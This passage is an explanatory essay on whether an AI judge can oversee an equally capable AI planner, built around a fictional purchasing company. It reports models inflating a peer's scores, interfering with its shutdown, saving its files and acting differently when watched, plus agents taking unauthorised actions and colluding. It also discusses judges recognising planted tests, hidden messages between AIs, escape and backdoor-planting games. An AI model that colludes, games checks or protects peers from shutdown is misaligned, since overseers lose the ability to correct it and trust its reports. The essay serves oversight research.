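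A developer could combine a capable world model with a critic that is only a simple learned formula. The world model would have no preferences, and the critic would be too simple to scheme. Together they might understand a plan as well as the planner does.

This simplicity makes new plans hard to judge. Suppose the critic has learned from past contracts to add one point for every 1,000 euros saved and subtract ten for every day the factory stands still. The only supplier of a part goes bankrupt, and the planner proposes buying the supplier's factory. The world model correctly predicts that this would save 200,000 euros, prevent any stoppage and make the company responsible for 900,000 euros of the supplier's pension debts. No past contract involved pension debts, so the critic gives them no weight and scores the plan at 200. The judge approves a ruinous purchase even though its world model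 predicted the debts. The critic misses this new kind of danger because of the same limitation that protects someone from craving heroin.

People often overcome this problem by thinking further ahead. Someone who has never tried heroin may avoid it because they picture losing their job and family, which their critic already rates as terrible. The judge's world model could likewise predict that the pension debts will eventually leave the company unable to pay for valves, stopping the factory. But something has to select the debts for this attention from the hundreds of consequences of buying a factory. The critic can't do this well because it gives the debts no weight. A cleverer process could, but it would need some idea of what matters to the company, and the important judgements would then happen outside the simple critic, where they are harder to inspect.

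The company could instead have people review every plan with a predicted consequence that the critic has never scored. The reviewers would see the pension debts before the company bought the factory, but they would have many plans to review if the planner kept finding new ways to buy valves.

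## Can rewards make a judge honest when its goals differ from ours?

If developers can't be sure that a judge has no goals, they could let it keep whatever goals it has and reward it for honesty. An accountant can audit a company honestly without caring about it, as long as she expects to lose more from a false report than she would gain. Similarly, the purchasing judge needs only a strong enough incentive to report the month-seven price increase, such as a victory over the planner or a payment for accuracy. Either incentive could fail if the judge and planner made a deal, so we'll assume for now that they don't cooperate.

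### Arguing before a weaker arbiter

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed having two AI systems argue in front of a person, here called the arbiter. Both systems receive the same question, give their answers and take turns making short statements. The arbiter then decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. One debater wins only if the other loses. The debaters can be about equally capable and both far more capable than the arbiter.

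Suppose the planner has to defend its valve contract against the judge, with a manager as arbiter. The planner says the contract saves 8 per cent. The judge answers that the price rises steeply in month seven. The planner replies that the company can leave at a month's notice, which seems to answer the objection. Then the judge points to a clause in the separate maintenance agreement that charges 50,000 euros for leaving within two years. The manager would not have found this clause herself, but she can read it, and the planner loses the debate unless it has an answer.

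The manager changed her mind more than once and had to check only one clause. The full case for or against the contract would cover every clause and everything the supplier might do, but a debate follows only one line of argument. Irving and colleagues compare this to Go, where an amateur can't assess a professional's moves but can see who wins the game. If both debaters always make their strongest point, the arbiter can infer something about the arguments they left out from the ones they made. The proposal depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, and Irving and colleagues treat whether this is true as an empirical question.

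They also prove a theorem about an idealised version, in which the arbiter is a computer program $H$ that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. The first debater can win on question $q$ if

$$\exists x_0\,\forall x_1\,\exists x_2\,\cdots\; H(q,x_0,x_1,x_2,\ldots)=1.$$

In words, the first player can open with a statement $x_0$ such that, whatever the opponent replies ($x_1$), the first player has a further statement $x_2$, and so on, until the arbiter accepts. According to the theorem, every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time arbiter for which perfect play over a polynomial number of turns produces the right answer.

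PSPACE includes the planning problems that a judge faces when it asks what a supplier could do after a plan is finished. In principle, a debate could settle such a question before an arbiter that can't plan at all. Suppose the world has 30 conditions, each true or false, and one debater claims that some series of moves leads from the end of the plan to a disastrous situation. The series needs at most about a billion moves ($2^{30}$), because a longer one would pass through some situation twice. The debater names the situation halfway along. The opponent picks the half that it thinks is impossible, and the debater names the midpoint of that half. After 30 rounds only one move is left, and the arbiter checks whether the rules allow it. If the series exists, a perfect debater can name a true midpoint every time. If it doesn't, at least one half is always impossible, and a perfect opponent will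 pick an impossible half.

The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, which real debaters don't, and that the arbiter never misjudges the last step. Training would also have to find the best way to play. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and don't expect real systems to reach all of PSPACE. They also worry that people may reject a sound argument because it contradicts what they already believe.

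### Six pixels of a handwritten digit

Irving and colleagues tested the idea on pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network that saw only six pixels of each picture. When the pixels were chosen at random, it named the right digit 59.4 per cent of the time. Then two debaters that could see the whole picture took turns revealing pixels, an honest one arguing for the right digit and a dishonest one for a wrong digit. Neither could misreport a pixel, but the dishonest debater could choose misleading ones. The honest debater won on 88.9 per cent of the pictures. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2 per cent for random pixels and 85.2 per cent for debate.

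The liar had to name its digit at the start. When it could instead change its digit during the game, the honest debater's success rate with six pixels fell to 74.4 per cent. This suggests that the company should make the planner commit to its claims about a contract before the judge questions them.

The honest debater usually won, even though both debaters could test thousands of continuations on the arbiter before each move and the liar therefore knew exactly how it would react. Some of the improvement over random pixels, however, may have come simply from having an informed and honest party choose half of them. The honest debater also knew the right answer and could see all the evidence for it, but in an argument about a contract, the judge may know that the planner's conclusion is wrong without knowing where the mistake is.

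### When neither debater can find the flaw

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano report this problem from debates about physics questions, with people as both debaters and arbiters. They had already found and fixed several other weaknesses. For instance, a dishonest debater could make a vague statement and later choose whichever meaning suited it, so they designed a rule that lets the opponent question a saved copy of the debater that doesn't know how the debate has gone since. But they had no fix for what they call *obfuscated arguments*, which are long arguments with a fatal error that neither debater can find.

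They illustrate this with RSA-2048, a number with 617 digits. A fast test shows that it isn't prime, but nobody knows a practical way to find its factors. A dishonest debater claims that it has no factors, then splits this into the claims that it has none below some number $X$ and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these is false but can't tell which without factoring the number. Splitting the claims further doesn't help.

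Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular trick would work, because an honest debater could explain why factors are hard to find. The dishonest physics arguments were harder to tell from honest ones. To build such an argument, the dishonest debater keeps adding supporting claims. Each claim would probably be true if the debater's answer were right, and would have about an even chance of being true if the answer were wrong. Eventually the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false claims to support almost any conclusion.

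The purchasing planner could defend relying on one supplier by listing 1,000 things that might go wrong and claiming that the company is protected against each. The judge knows enough about suppliers to be sure that the plan is unsafe, but doesn't know which claim is false. If only one claim is false, a manager who checks one at random has a 99.9 per cent chance of finding nothing wrong. She would see much the same if the planner's argument were sound and a dishonest judge insisted that it contained a flaw somewhere. Her verdict, and the reward based on it, would then depend little on who was right.

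Making the judge as capable as the planner doesn't help here, because neither can find the flaw. Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can essentially trust only the conclusions that the debaters have the computing power to verify, far fewer than the theorem seemed to imply.

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed debates that an honest debater can win in a polynomial number of steps, even if its opponent takes exponentially many. But the debaters have to write out the whole argument in a form people can check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this written argument can be too long for an AI to produce, even when the AI's own reasoning is short.

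### Letting the judge be unsure

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, keep the debates short by giving the second debater an easier job. The *prover*, which here would be the planner, splits its claim into smaller ones. The *estimator*, which would be the judge, states how probable each of these is. The prover then picks a claim, says whether its probability is too high or too low, and splits it again. In the last round a person settles the remaining claim, and the prover receives

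$$a(z-\hat p),$$

where $z$ is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, $\hat p$ is the estimator's probability, and $a$ is 1 if the prover called that probability too low and −1 if it called it too high. Earlier rounds have similar rewards for catching the estimator in an inconsistency.

Suppose the planner's argument consists of four claims, exactly one of which is false, and nobody can tell which. The judge gives each a probability of 75 per cent and says that the argument as a whole fails. If the planner objects that 75 per cent is too low for one of them, it gains 0.25 when that claim is true and loses 0.75 when it is false, for an average of

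$$0.75\times0.25-0.25\times0.75=0.$$

The judge no longer has to find the false claim, so the planner gains nothing by hiding it. This is close to Jessica Taylor's condition that the planner can't predict the judge's mistakes.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any prover there is an estimator that the prover can't beat on average and that needs computing power comparable to the prover's. The computing power needed grows very quickly with the number of claims in each round, so each round can include only a few. The proof shows only that such an estimator exists. Its procedure for constructing one requires the true answers, so developers can't run it and would have to hope that ordinary training finds a similar one.

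An honest prover can also lose if small chances of error in its claims add up to a large chance of error in its conclusion. To guarantee that it wins, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require *stability*, which means that if each smaller claim has at most a probability $\varepsilon$ of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability $\rho\varepsilon$ of being wrong, where $\rho$ is a fairly small number. If a drug worked in two thirds of its studies, critics would have to overturn a quarter of those positive results to erase the majority, and $\rho$ is 4. An argument that fails if any one of its 50 steps is false has a $\rho$ of 50. A larger $\rho$ also means more training, since developers may need on the order of $\rho^d$ debates of $d$ rounds before they see a useful signal. With five rounds, that is about 1,000 debates when $\rho$ is 4 and about 300 million when it is 50.

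The method rejects unstable arguments even when they are correct. This is reasonable for a company that can turn down a good contract, but it would also reject any plan whose safety depends on every step. The guarantees hold only on average, so an individual verdict can still be wrong. The theory is also still being revised, and the July 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier one.

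Brown-Cohen and colleagues see some positive signs in experiments on standard datasets where language models act as both debaters and arbiters. But an arbiter may respond to the style of an argument as well as its content. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) separates the two by keeping the facts and conclusion of each turn fixed and varying only the style, so any change in the verdict must come from the style.

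A judge can also win honestly while serving a goal of its own. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that even when the verdict is correct, a debater can choose which true claims to present. If the purchasing judge favoured a particular supplier, it could defeat every bad contract with arguments that also made that supplier look good.

### Paying someone to check the till

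In a debate, the arbiter sees the evidence before deciding who wins, but often a monitor's report is the only evidence available. Suppose Ann owns a restaurant and asks Bob to compare the till with the bills every night and report any mismatch. If she pays him a bonus for each mismatch, he can report one every night without looking. If she pays him the same whatever he reports, he has no reason to lie, but also no reason to count the money.

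The example comes from a 2010 draft of the economist David Rahman's article *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (2012). He proposes that Ann sometimes secretly take money from the till. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he doesn't. Bob has to count the money to know which report will earn his wage. Airport security does something similar when it puts images of bombs on inspectors' X-ray screens.

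Suppose the purchasing company secretly arranges faults in a share $q$ of the contracts that the judge sees. Checking a contract properly costs the judge $c$, in effort or computing time, and it receives a reward $R$ for each arranged fault it reports. On average, checking a contract earns it $qR$, so it will check only if

$$R>\frac{c}{q}.$$

If $c$ is 1 and $q$ is 10 per cent, $R$ must be more than 10. If the company arranges faults in only 1 per cent of contracts, $R$ must be more than 100. If the company can't offer more than 20, it has to arrange faults in more than 5 per cent of contracts.

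The judge must also lose something for a false alarm, or it could flag every contract without reading any. By the same reasoning, the penalty must exceed $c/(1-q)$, which is about 1.1 when $q$ is 10 per cent.

Rahman's scheme can punish a judge for reporting a real fault. If a waiter steals from the till on a night when Ann took nothing, Bob loses his wage by reporting it. This doesn't happen in Rahman's model, where the worker shirks only when the principal secretly asks him to. The company can't assume this about its planner, so when the judge reports a flaw the company didn't plant, the company would have to investigate before treating the report as false. That may be manageable, since a flaw is often easy to confirm once somebody has pointed it out.

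### A judge that recognises the tests

The calculation changes if the judge can spot a planted fault without checking the contract properly. Suppose $R$ is 11 and $q$ is 10 per cent. An honest judge then earns 1.1 per contract on average, minus 1 for checking, which leaves 0.1. If a quick look uses up only 0.1 and reveals which faults the company planted, a judge that relies on quick looks earns the same 1.1 and keeps 1.0. Doubling the reward adds 1.1 to both, so the judge that relies on quick looks still keeps 0.9 more. It would have a perfect record on the company's tests without ever looking for real faults.

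An equally capable judge might well notice such differences, especially if employees write the faults and the planner writes everything else. The company could ask the planner to write some bad contracts on purpose, as Rahman's principal does with Friday. These would look like the planner's other work, but the planner would know which contracts were tests and could tell the judge. Rahman acknowledges that his scheme fails if the worker tells the monitor which cases are tests, and Strulovici (2021), in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, finds that when monitors can make corrupt deals with one another, no limited reward keeps them honest. Even if the planner and judge made no deal, the tests would cover only the kinds of fault that somebody had thought to ask for.

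### A judge that wants something more than its reward

Suppose the tests are good enough that the judge can't recognise them, but it wants one supplier to gain control over the company. Letting a real contract of that kind through is worth $G$ to it. If 99 of every 100 bad contracts are tests, then each time the judge approves one it gives up a reward of 11 for a 1 per cent chance of getting $G$. It does better by lying only if

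$$0.01\,G>11,$$

or if $G$ is more than 1,100. If it could tell which contract was real, it would lie whenever $G$ was more than 11. Well-disguised tests therefore make this judge a hundred times harder to tempt.

Rewards don't help if $G$ is a million. The company could dismiss a judge after its first missed test, ending all its future rewards, but a judge that values one real failure more than everything it could ever earn would still risk dismissal. It could also behave perfectly until it saw a contract that it was sure wasn't a test.

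Rahman's results assume that what a monitor can gain by disobeying is limited, and that the principal knows roughly what the limit is. An employer can usually make a fair guess at this limit for an accountant, who wants much the same things as other people, but nobody can do so for an AI whose training gave it an unintended goal. Byrnes's side objects that a judge with foresight will notice when honesty stops serving its goals. Whether honesty stops serving them depends on this unknown limit, $G$.

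### What a judge learns from being paid

Bob already wanted money when Ann hired him, whereas training with rewards changes the judge. It makes whatever earned a reward more likely next time, and the judge may end up wanting accurate verdicts, high scores or something unrelated that accurate verdicts happened to serve.

The company would do best with a judge that has come to want accuracy. The arranged faults would have taught it that goal, and it would no longer need rewards, but it would also be much closer to the aligned judge that incentives were supposed to replace. A judge that wants high scores is more like a paid employee. It will keep checking contracts as long as its scores depend on them, though it would rather change the scores directly if it could. A judge with some unrelated goal doesn't value scores in themselves, and no choice of $R$ will keep it honest.

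The reward may no longer exist when the judge gives its verdict. Irving and colleagues intend debate mainly for training, after which a system can answer without an opponent. Its honesty would then be a habit learned from winning debates. That might be enough for ordinary valve contracts, but a habit is a weaker protection than a reward that still depends on the current verdict.

The company could instead offer the judge something it wants while it works, such as more computing time. But the company would have to know what the judge wants, and the judge could use any computing time it received for other purposes.

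### What economists' models leave out

The *principal-agent problem* is economists' name for the difficulty of getting someone to act on your behalf. In their models, agents typically gain only modestly at the principal's expense. The economist Robin Hanson has argued that this counts against predictions of enormous losses from AI agents. Competition could also limit what agents gain, since copying an AI is much easier than training another accountant.

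However, nearly all of these models assume that the principal knows every action the agent could take. If the company doesn't realise that its judge could improve its forecasts by influencing a supplier's bank, it may reward the judge for doing so. An economist can easily model this, but the result follows directly from the assumption that the company didn't know. The dispute about AI is mostly about how likely a company is to overlook something like this, and the models can't be used to estimate that.

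Economists also rarely study principals who are less capable than their agents. When they limit someone's reasoning, it is usually the agent's, as when a firm exploits its customers' mistakes. Small changes in a model can change which contract works best, so a result about restaurant tills may not carry over to an AI judge. In most models, somebody can enforce the contract. That assumption is reasonable for a judge that the company can switch off or replace, but less so for one that could copy itself elsewhere.

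Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, study an AI that chooses when to act alone and when to ask a person. They prove that, under certain conditions, if the AI benefits from acting alone more often, the person is no worse off. One condition is that when either side changes its behaviour, its own payoff changes by exactly as much as a quantity that both payoffs include. Designers can try to meet this condition through the scores they assign, but if a judge also cares about something outside those scores, the condition fails and the guarantee no longer applies to that judge.

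## Would a judge and a planner with different goals work together against us?

Suppose the purchasing planner wants only low spending over six months, while the judge wants one particular supplier to do well. Neither cares about the company or the other's goal. The judge notices the month-seven price increase in the valve contract, and the company will reward it for reporting the increase. But the planner offers something worth more to the judge than the reward: if the judge approves the contract, the planner will order all the company's pipes from the judge's favourite supplier. Both get more of what they want, and the company pays the higher valve price from month seven.

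Giving the judge different goals from the planner's doesn't stop them colluding. Yudkowsky expects sufficiently capable AIs to make deals with each other as a matter of course. He thinks twenty superintelligences with different goals would cooperate with each other and leave people out. Each could reason about another's code to work out whether it would keep a promise. People can't do that, so an AI has little to gain from being the kind of system that keeps its promises to them.

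In one of his examples, an AI that secretly wants to make staples designs microscopic machines, and another that secretly wants to make paperclips checks the design. The designer doesn't have to know what the checker wants. It can commit to giving half the universe to any checker that approves the design, and a checker that can verify this commitment gets more of what it wants by approving. Alternatively, the designer could hide a new AI in the machines, built so that a superhuman checker can see it will divide everything between the designer and the checker.

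The online supplement's *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?* compares the situation to a city of sociopaths governed by a few children. The sociopaths start out in rival factions, and the children use a chest of treasure to reward anyone who informs on a plot. This works until the sociopaths can take the chest. The supplement adds that misaligned AIs would have a special reason to collude if people used them to solve alignment, because success would end their chance of ever taking control, and that the temptation would be greatest when the work was nearly finished.

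These arguments are about AIs far more capable than people. Yudkowsky says human-level intelligences couldn't verify the commitment in his example, and he accepts that relatively weak AIs might fail to cooperate. He doubts that such AIs could do enough to protect the world from stronger ones. An equally capable judge and planner could be well below the level he has in mind, so we need to ask what a deal between them would require.

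### What the deal requires

To work together, the judge and planner need a way to communicate. The planner can always send messages in its plans, which the judge has to read, and the judge can reply through its verdict. According to the supplement, today's AIs can send each other secret messages even when developers trained them separately. The company could have a simple program rewrite every plan in a standard form, which would remove messages hidden in the wording but not those hidden in the quantities. The two might not need messages if each could predict which deal the other would accept, which would be easiest for copies of one model.

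The judge and the planner also have to trust each other. The judge approves the valve contract now in return for a promise about which pipes the planner will order later, but by then the planner would rather buy cheaper ones. If they never had to deal with each other again, it would break its promise. Over six months it will need more approvals, so it has a reason to keep its word, at least until the last contract. Yudkowsky's AIs solve this problem by examining each other's code. Nobody can yet tell from a neural network's weights whether it will keep a promise, and an AI of roughly human ability may not be able to either.

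The judge and the planner would work together only if both could gain from it. Debate tries to prevent this by letting one system win only when the other loses, but systems that compete for a score may still have interests in common. Suppose each of two AIs values being in control at 1 and any other outcome at 0. Each gets 0 if people shut both down, but 0.5 on average if the AIs escape together and toss a coin for control. They would have no reason to cooperate if each wanted to stop the other as much as it wanted to win, but Yudkowsky doubts that anyone can train goals so exactly opposed.

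The judge and planner could still fail to agree on how to divide the gain. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo "equilibrium"* discusses how agents that can make conditional commitments may still end up with incompatible demands. If a deal is worth 10 in total and each side has committed to accepting no less than 6, they can't reach an agreement. One side could wait to see what the other demands, but then the other has a reason to demand nearly everything. The Center doesn't claim such failures are inevitable.

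Finally, the judge and the planner must both expect that nobody will find out they are working together. The company could send the judge fake offers in the planner's name and reward it for reporting them, much as Rahman's restaurant owner takes money from her own till. The judge would then have to treat any offer from the planner as a possible test.

Warning AI agents that they will be monitored may not be enough to prevent collusion. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) describes experiments with AI agents that make market decisions. Telling the agents that their behaviour or thoughts would be monitored generally reduced collusion only slightly. One agent with an implicit prompt to collude did so significantly more when told that its thoughts would be monitored, although its written reasoning looked no more collusive to the AI models that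 graded it. Actually getting caught might have deterred the agents more than a warning did.

### Drexler's case for many judges

The engineer Eric Drexler thinks researchers have neglected a promising approach because they believe AIs will inevitably collude. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), he restates his argument that developers can easily prevent collusion, even among superintelligent systems that answer questions. He argues that collusion gets harder with more systems and greater differences in their knowledge, abilities and roles.

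Drexler lists conditions that help collusion: the participants are few, have similar histories and goals, can communicate freely and observe each other's repeated decisions, and can still succeed if one of them drops out. A developer can reverse each of these conditions. The purchasing company could use several judges with different training, reward some of them for finding mistakes in the others' verdicts, and stop them from exchanging messages. It could also give each judge one contract with no memory of earlier ones, and have people investigate whenever even one judge objects.

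Extra judges add little protection if they all reason alike, because they can all make the same mistake. One commenter raised this kind of problem with Drexler, pointing out that the most powerful models learn from much of the same text.

Drexler replied that he claims only that some arrangements prevent collusion, so one that fails doesn't refute him. His logic is right, and it's a good answer to anyone who says that capable AIs must always collude. But the company needs to know whether its own arrangement would prevent collusion.

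Yudkowsky argues that if twenty entities much smarter than us would all gain from cooperating, they may find a way to do it that we didn't think of. He also thinks an AI that never thinks about minds would be safer to build than a group of AIs that watch each other for deception, because the watching gives them practice at reasoning about deception. An AI judge can hardly avoid that practice, since it has to consider how the planner might deceive it.

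Even if Drexler is right, his argument offers little reassurance about a single judge that oversees a single planner for six months. There are only two of them, and they deal with each other repeatedly, so each can learn what to expect from the other. Drexler would also prefer judges with no history, which conflicts with the earlier proposal to have a judge follow the project from the start and save most of the work of catching up. The company could compromise by keeping one experienced judge and having new ones re-examine a random sample of its approvals.

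*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) proposes separate overseers that watch prices and bids for suspiciously stable patterns and check messages for hidden signals. In response, they can limit how often agents act, make some choices random or alert people. These overseers would have no stake in the reward the other agents pursue. That is a sensible precaution, but the purchasing judge had no stake in low spending either, and the planner gave it a stake in approving the contract by offering the pipe orders.

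### Godzilla and the voters

John Wentworth's *Godzilla Strategies* compares having one AI oversee another to asking Godzilla to protect Tokyo from Mega-Godzilla. He mentions an agreement between the monsters as one possible failure, but he mainly argues that solving the known problems isn't enough, because something unexpected always goes wrong and these plans leave no way to recover. If the judge fails, people won't notice, because they were relying on it to find problems they couldn't spot themselves.

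One commenter replied that weaker parties routinely do better when stronger or better-informed ones compete for their approval. Customers do better with several sellers than with a monopoly, and small states get better treatment when more than one superpower wants their allegiance. Even ruthless politicians treat people better when they could lose an election. The commenter also argued that the alternative to a planner and a judge is two copies of the planner, or one twice as big, so using a judge doesn't add another dangerous system. With two different systems, people can reward whichever is more helpful.

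Wentworth answered that people would have too little to offer. In his analogy, Godzillas fighting each other would gain less from human help than from being free to step on people. He expects much the same from AIs once they reach roughly human level, partly because they can easily copy themselves. Another commenter said that competition can also make the powerful exploit the weak more ruthlessly, depending on whether the weak can choose among the powerful.

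For now, developers decide which version of a model to keep, and the purchasing company decides which judge to use next month. While that lasts, the comparison with voters is fair. But customers benefit from competing sellers only if the sellers don't form a cartel. These examples therefore show what people would gain from rivalry between AIs, but not that the AIs would remain rivals.

Other commenters pointed out that engineers constantly build reliable systems from unreliable parts. Suppose the planner does something harmful in 10 per cent of months and the judge misses 10 per cent of these cases. If the failures are independent, harm gets through in 1 per cent of months. One reply was that a planner choosing when to misbehave is more like an attacker than a faulty disk. If the judge has agreed to let the harm through in half of the bad months, and still misses 10 per cent of the rest,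 harm gets through in 5.5 per cent of months.

That is still better than 10 per cent. A commenter made a similar point about an overseer that can only switch the other AI off. If the overseer fails, people are no worse off than they would be without it, unless they took more risks because they trusted it. The company might take such risks, for example by doubling the planner's budget once it had a judge.

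### The price of a truthful report

In 1986 the economist Jean Tirole published a model of this problem with a principal, a supervisor and an agent. The agent knows how easy its job is and can profit if the principal doesn't know. The supervisor sometimes finds evidence of how easy the job is. It can't forge evidence, but it can hide what it finds, and the agent can pay it to do so.

Suppose that hiding the evidence is worth 5 to the agent, which will therefore pay up to 5. Side payments are awkward to make, so in a common version of the model only part of the money reaches the supervisor. If that part is 80 per cent, the best bribe is worth 4 to the supervisor, and the principal must pay at least 4 for a truthful report. In general, the reward $R$ must satisfy

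$$R\ge kB,$$

where $B$ is what concealment is worth to the agent and $k$ is the share of a side payment that reaches the supervisor. The principal pays only when there is something to report. If that happens in one case in ten, the average cost is 0.4 per case. In Tirole's model, the principal can do no better than to offer a contract that leaves the other two with nothing to gain by colluding.

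The purchasing company may be able to pay less, because its judge has to worry about broken promises and exposure. Let $q$ be the chance that the planner keeps its promise, $e$ the chance that the company discovers the deal, and $F$ the penalty if it does. If a discovered deal pays the judge nothing, the company needs

$$R\ge(1-e)\,q\,k\,B-eF.$$

With $q$ at 50 per cent, $e$ at 20 per cent and $F$ at 2, the minimum reward falls from 4 to 1.2. But if concealment is worth 5,000 instead of 5, the minimum rises to about 1,600, because the bribe grows with the stakes while the penalty stays at 2.

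High stakes alone don't make the reward unaffordable. If the planner's gain comes entirely at the company's expense, concealment worth 5,000 to the planner costs the company at least 5,000, so paying 4,000 to prevent it is worthwhile. The reward can become unaffordable when the planner stands to gain more than the company could ever pay. Suppose the company is worth 1 million and the planner values escaping human control at 10 million, in whatever units matter to the judge. With $k$ at 80 per cent and no risk of broken promises or exposure, the planner can offer 8 million, which the company can't match.

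The reward also works only if the company keeps control of it. If the deal would let the judge and planner take over the company's accounts, the judge could get the reward without reporting anything. The judge also has to trust the company's promise, just as colluding would require it to trust the planner's. It might expect that a company shocked by its report would stop using all AI, including the judge.

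For ordinary purchases, the company would often do better to stop the planner from delivering a bribe than to outbid it. If the planner controls nothing the judge wants, $k$ is zero and the size of $B$ doesn't matter. The company could, for instance, let a person choose the pipe supplier. This precaution fails if the hidden plan would give the planner control of far more than pipe orders, because the planner could reward the judge afterwards.

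### Models that protect each other without a deal

AI agents have already cooperated against their developers' wishes. *Peer Preservation in LLMs* recounts that, in the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents built a message board without permission and took unauthorised actions to help each other. But these agents were working on a task, and an agent that helps another agent with its work might still report it if asked to judge it.

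Potter and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to that in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*. They gave eight leading models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, jobs that would lead to another model's shutdown if they followed their instructions. Kahn (2026) explains in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* that each job was set at a fictional AI company, where a model had to assess another model's work or manage its files. The model learned from its surroundings how well the two had worked together before, and nobody asked it to protect the other model.

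All eight models showed some tendency to protect another model. They inflated its scores, interfered with its shutdown or saved its files, and some behaved differently when they thought people were watching. In some tests, they protected models they had cooperated well with up to 99 per cent of the time. They also protected uncooperative models, though less often. Claude Haiku 4.5 sometimes openly refused to do the job, arguing that the other model deserved an appeal.

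The inflated scores are the most worrying result for anyone who relies on AI judges. In one test, the judge had to mark 20 answers that the researchers had designed to fall below the passing score. The inflated scores weren't part of a bargain of the kind Tirole studied, because the other model had offered nothing in return. Offering the judge a bigger reward than the planner could might not help if the judge isn't acting for a bribe.

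*Peer Preservation in LLMs* repeated the main tests on five of the models, with 50 runs for each combination of model, task and relationship. It confirmed that models protect others more after good cooperation, but it did not confirm the original rates. The results for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the original ones, while some for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. The original researchers also got different results from their first ones when they ran Gemini 3 Flash again with the same set-up. The most striking percentages may therefore apply only to one version of a model at one time.

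The replication also replaced the other AI with a human employee who would be fired after a low score. Four models protected the employee about as much as they had protected an AI. Fortune (2026) quotes the original researchers as suggesting a general aversion to harming other agents, or perhaps "something resembling AI solidarity". The similar treatment of the employee supports the first explanation, though a study of this size could have missed a modest difference.

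Role play could explain some of the behaviour. The tests describe two colleagues, a record of their friendship and a threat to one of them, and a language model may continue that story as a human author would. The wording of prompts also matters. Kahn reports that Google DeepMind traced earlier cases of models resisting their own shutdown largely to prompts that stressed the importance of the assigned goal, and that the behaviour almost disappeared without such language. Dawn Song, who led the new research, says her team's prompts didn't contain any. That removes one explanation, but the record of past cooperation could still have prompted the models to act like loyal friends.

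Misunderstanding is a less likely explanation, at least for Kimi K2.5. In 99 per cent of the cases in which it misbehaved, its written reasoning included both an acknowledgement of the conflict with its instructions and a justification for going ahead. More reasoning made Gemini 3 Flash more likely to protect the other model, but made Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.2 less likely to.

A purchasing judge that inflates scores because it is playing a loyal colleague does the same damage as one with a real attachment to the planner. In either case, the company could try not telling the judge who wrote the contract or what a bad verdict would mean for the planner. But an equally capable judge might guess both, especially after six months of reading the same planner's work.

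## How well do AI models judge models as strong as themselves?

An AI judge can misjudge a contract even if it doesn't know who wrote it and has no reason to protect the writer. Several research groups have measured how often AI models catch each other's mistakes and misbehaviour. Few deliberately paired a judge with an equally strong system, but some compared enough models to suggest how well a judge does when the two are about equal.

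### Rating judges like chess players

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, had 14 language models play four games against each other. In each game, one side tries to get past oversight and the other, the judge, tries to stop it. The researchers call the side that tries to get past Houdini. They turned the results into *Elo ratings*, the system that chess players use. If the judge has a rating of $E_J$ and Houdini has a rating of $E_H$, the judge's chance of winning is

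$$\frac{1}{1+10^{(E_H-E_J)/400}}.$$

With equal ratings, each side has a 50 per cent chance of winning. A judge rated 400 points higher has odds of ten to one, or about 91 per cent.

However, two equally capable models can still have unequal ratings in a particular game. The researchers show this with a counting game in which players take turns counting up by one to four numbers, and whoever says 21 wins. The first player can always win by saying 1 and then ending later turns on 6, 11, 16 and 21. Once both players are capable enough to find this strategy, the result depends only on who goes first.

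Oversight games can favour one side, so each model has one rating as a judge and another as Houdini. The researchers measured general ability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. If a model has a rating of 1,200 as a judge and 1,000 as Houdini, it will win about 76 per cent of the time when judging a copy of itself.

The game closest to the purchasing judge's work is Backdoor Code, in which Houdini hides a backdoor in a working program. The program must still pass its original tests, which Houdini can't see, but give a wrong result for at least one input that Houdini chooses. The judge then says whether the program contains a backdoor. Even the strongest Houdinis won barely more than half of their games against the weakest judges. Since hiding and detecting backdoors both improved with general ability, a judge facing an equally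 capable Houdini should have won about half the time or more.

This scoring makes the judges look better than they were. A judge also won whenever Houdini failed to produce a working backdoor in five attempts, which happened often even with strong Houdinis. False alarms didn't count against the judge, so one that called every program suspicious would never have lost.

Stronger Houdinis won more often because more of their backdoors worked. A given judge was no more likely to miss a working backdoor if a stronger model had written it. That is encouraging, but Engels and colleagues say that most of the successful backdoors would typically be obvious to a human reviewer, so the AI judges were missing things that people could see.

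Houdini's rating rose faster with general ability than the judge's did, so an equally capable judge loses its advantage as both improve. Suppose the judge starts 200 points ahead, and each extra point of general ability adds 1 point to Houdini's rating but only 0.2 to the judge's. The two are even after 250 extra points, and the judge wins only 24 per cent of the time after 500. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* warns in its blog version that a future model could be better at planting backdoors than at finding them.

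In the other three games, judging mostly improved faster.

| Game | What the judge does | What improves faster with general ability | A reason for caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor Code | Looks for a hidden fault in a program | Planting faults | Houdini often fails before the judge sees anything |
| Mafia | Joins four other villagers in looking for a secret killer | Judging | Five judges face one Houdini |
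| Debate | Picks a winner after three rounds of argument | Judging, on most sets of questions | The debaters don't cooperate with each other |
| Wargames | Plans precautions against an AI's escape | Judging | A third model decides what happens |

More capable judges did better in Wargames, but escapes were still common overall. Engels and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions from the escape rate, because the models only described their plans and describing an escape is very different from carrying one out. The models are also old by now. The strongest was a version of GPT-4o from early 2025.

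### What equal judges mean for the ladder

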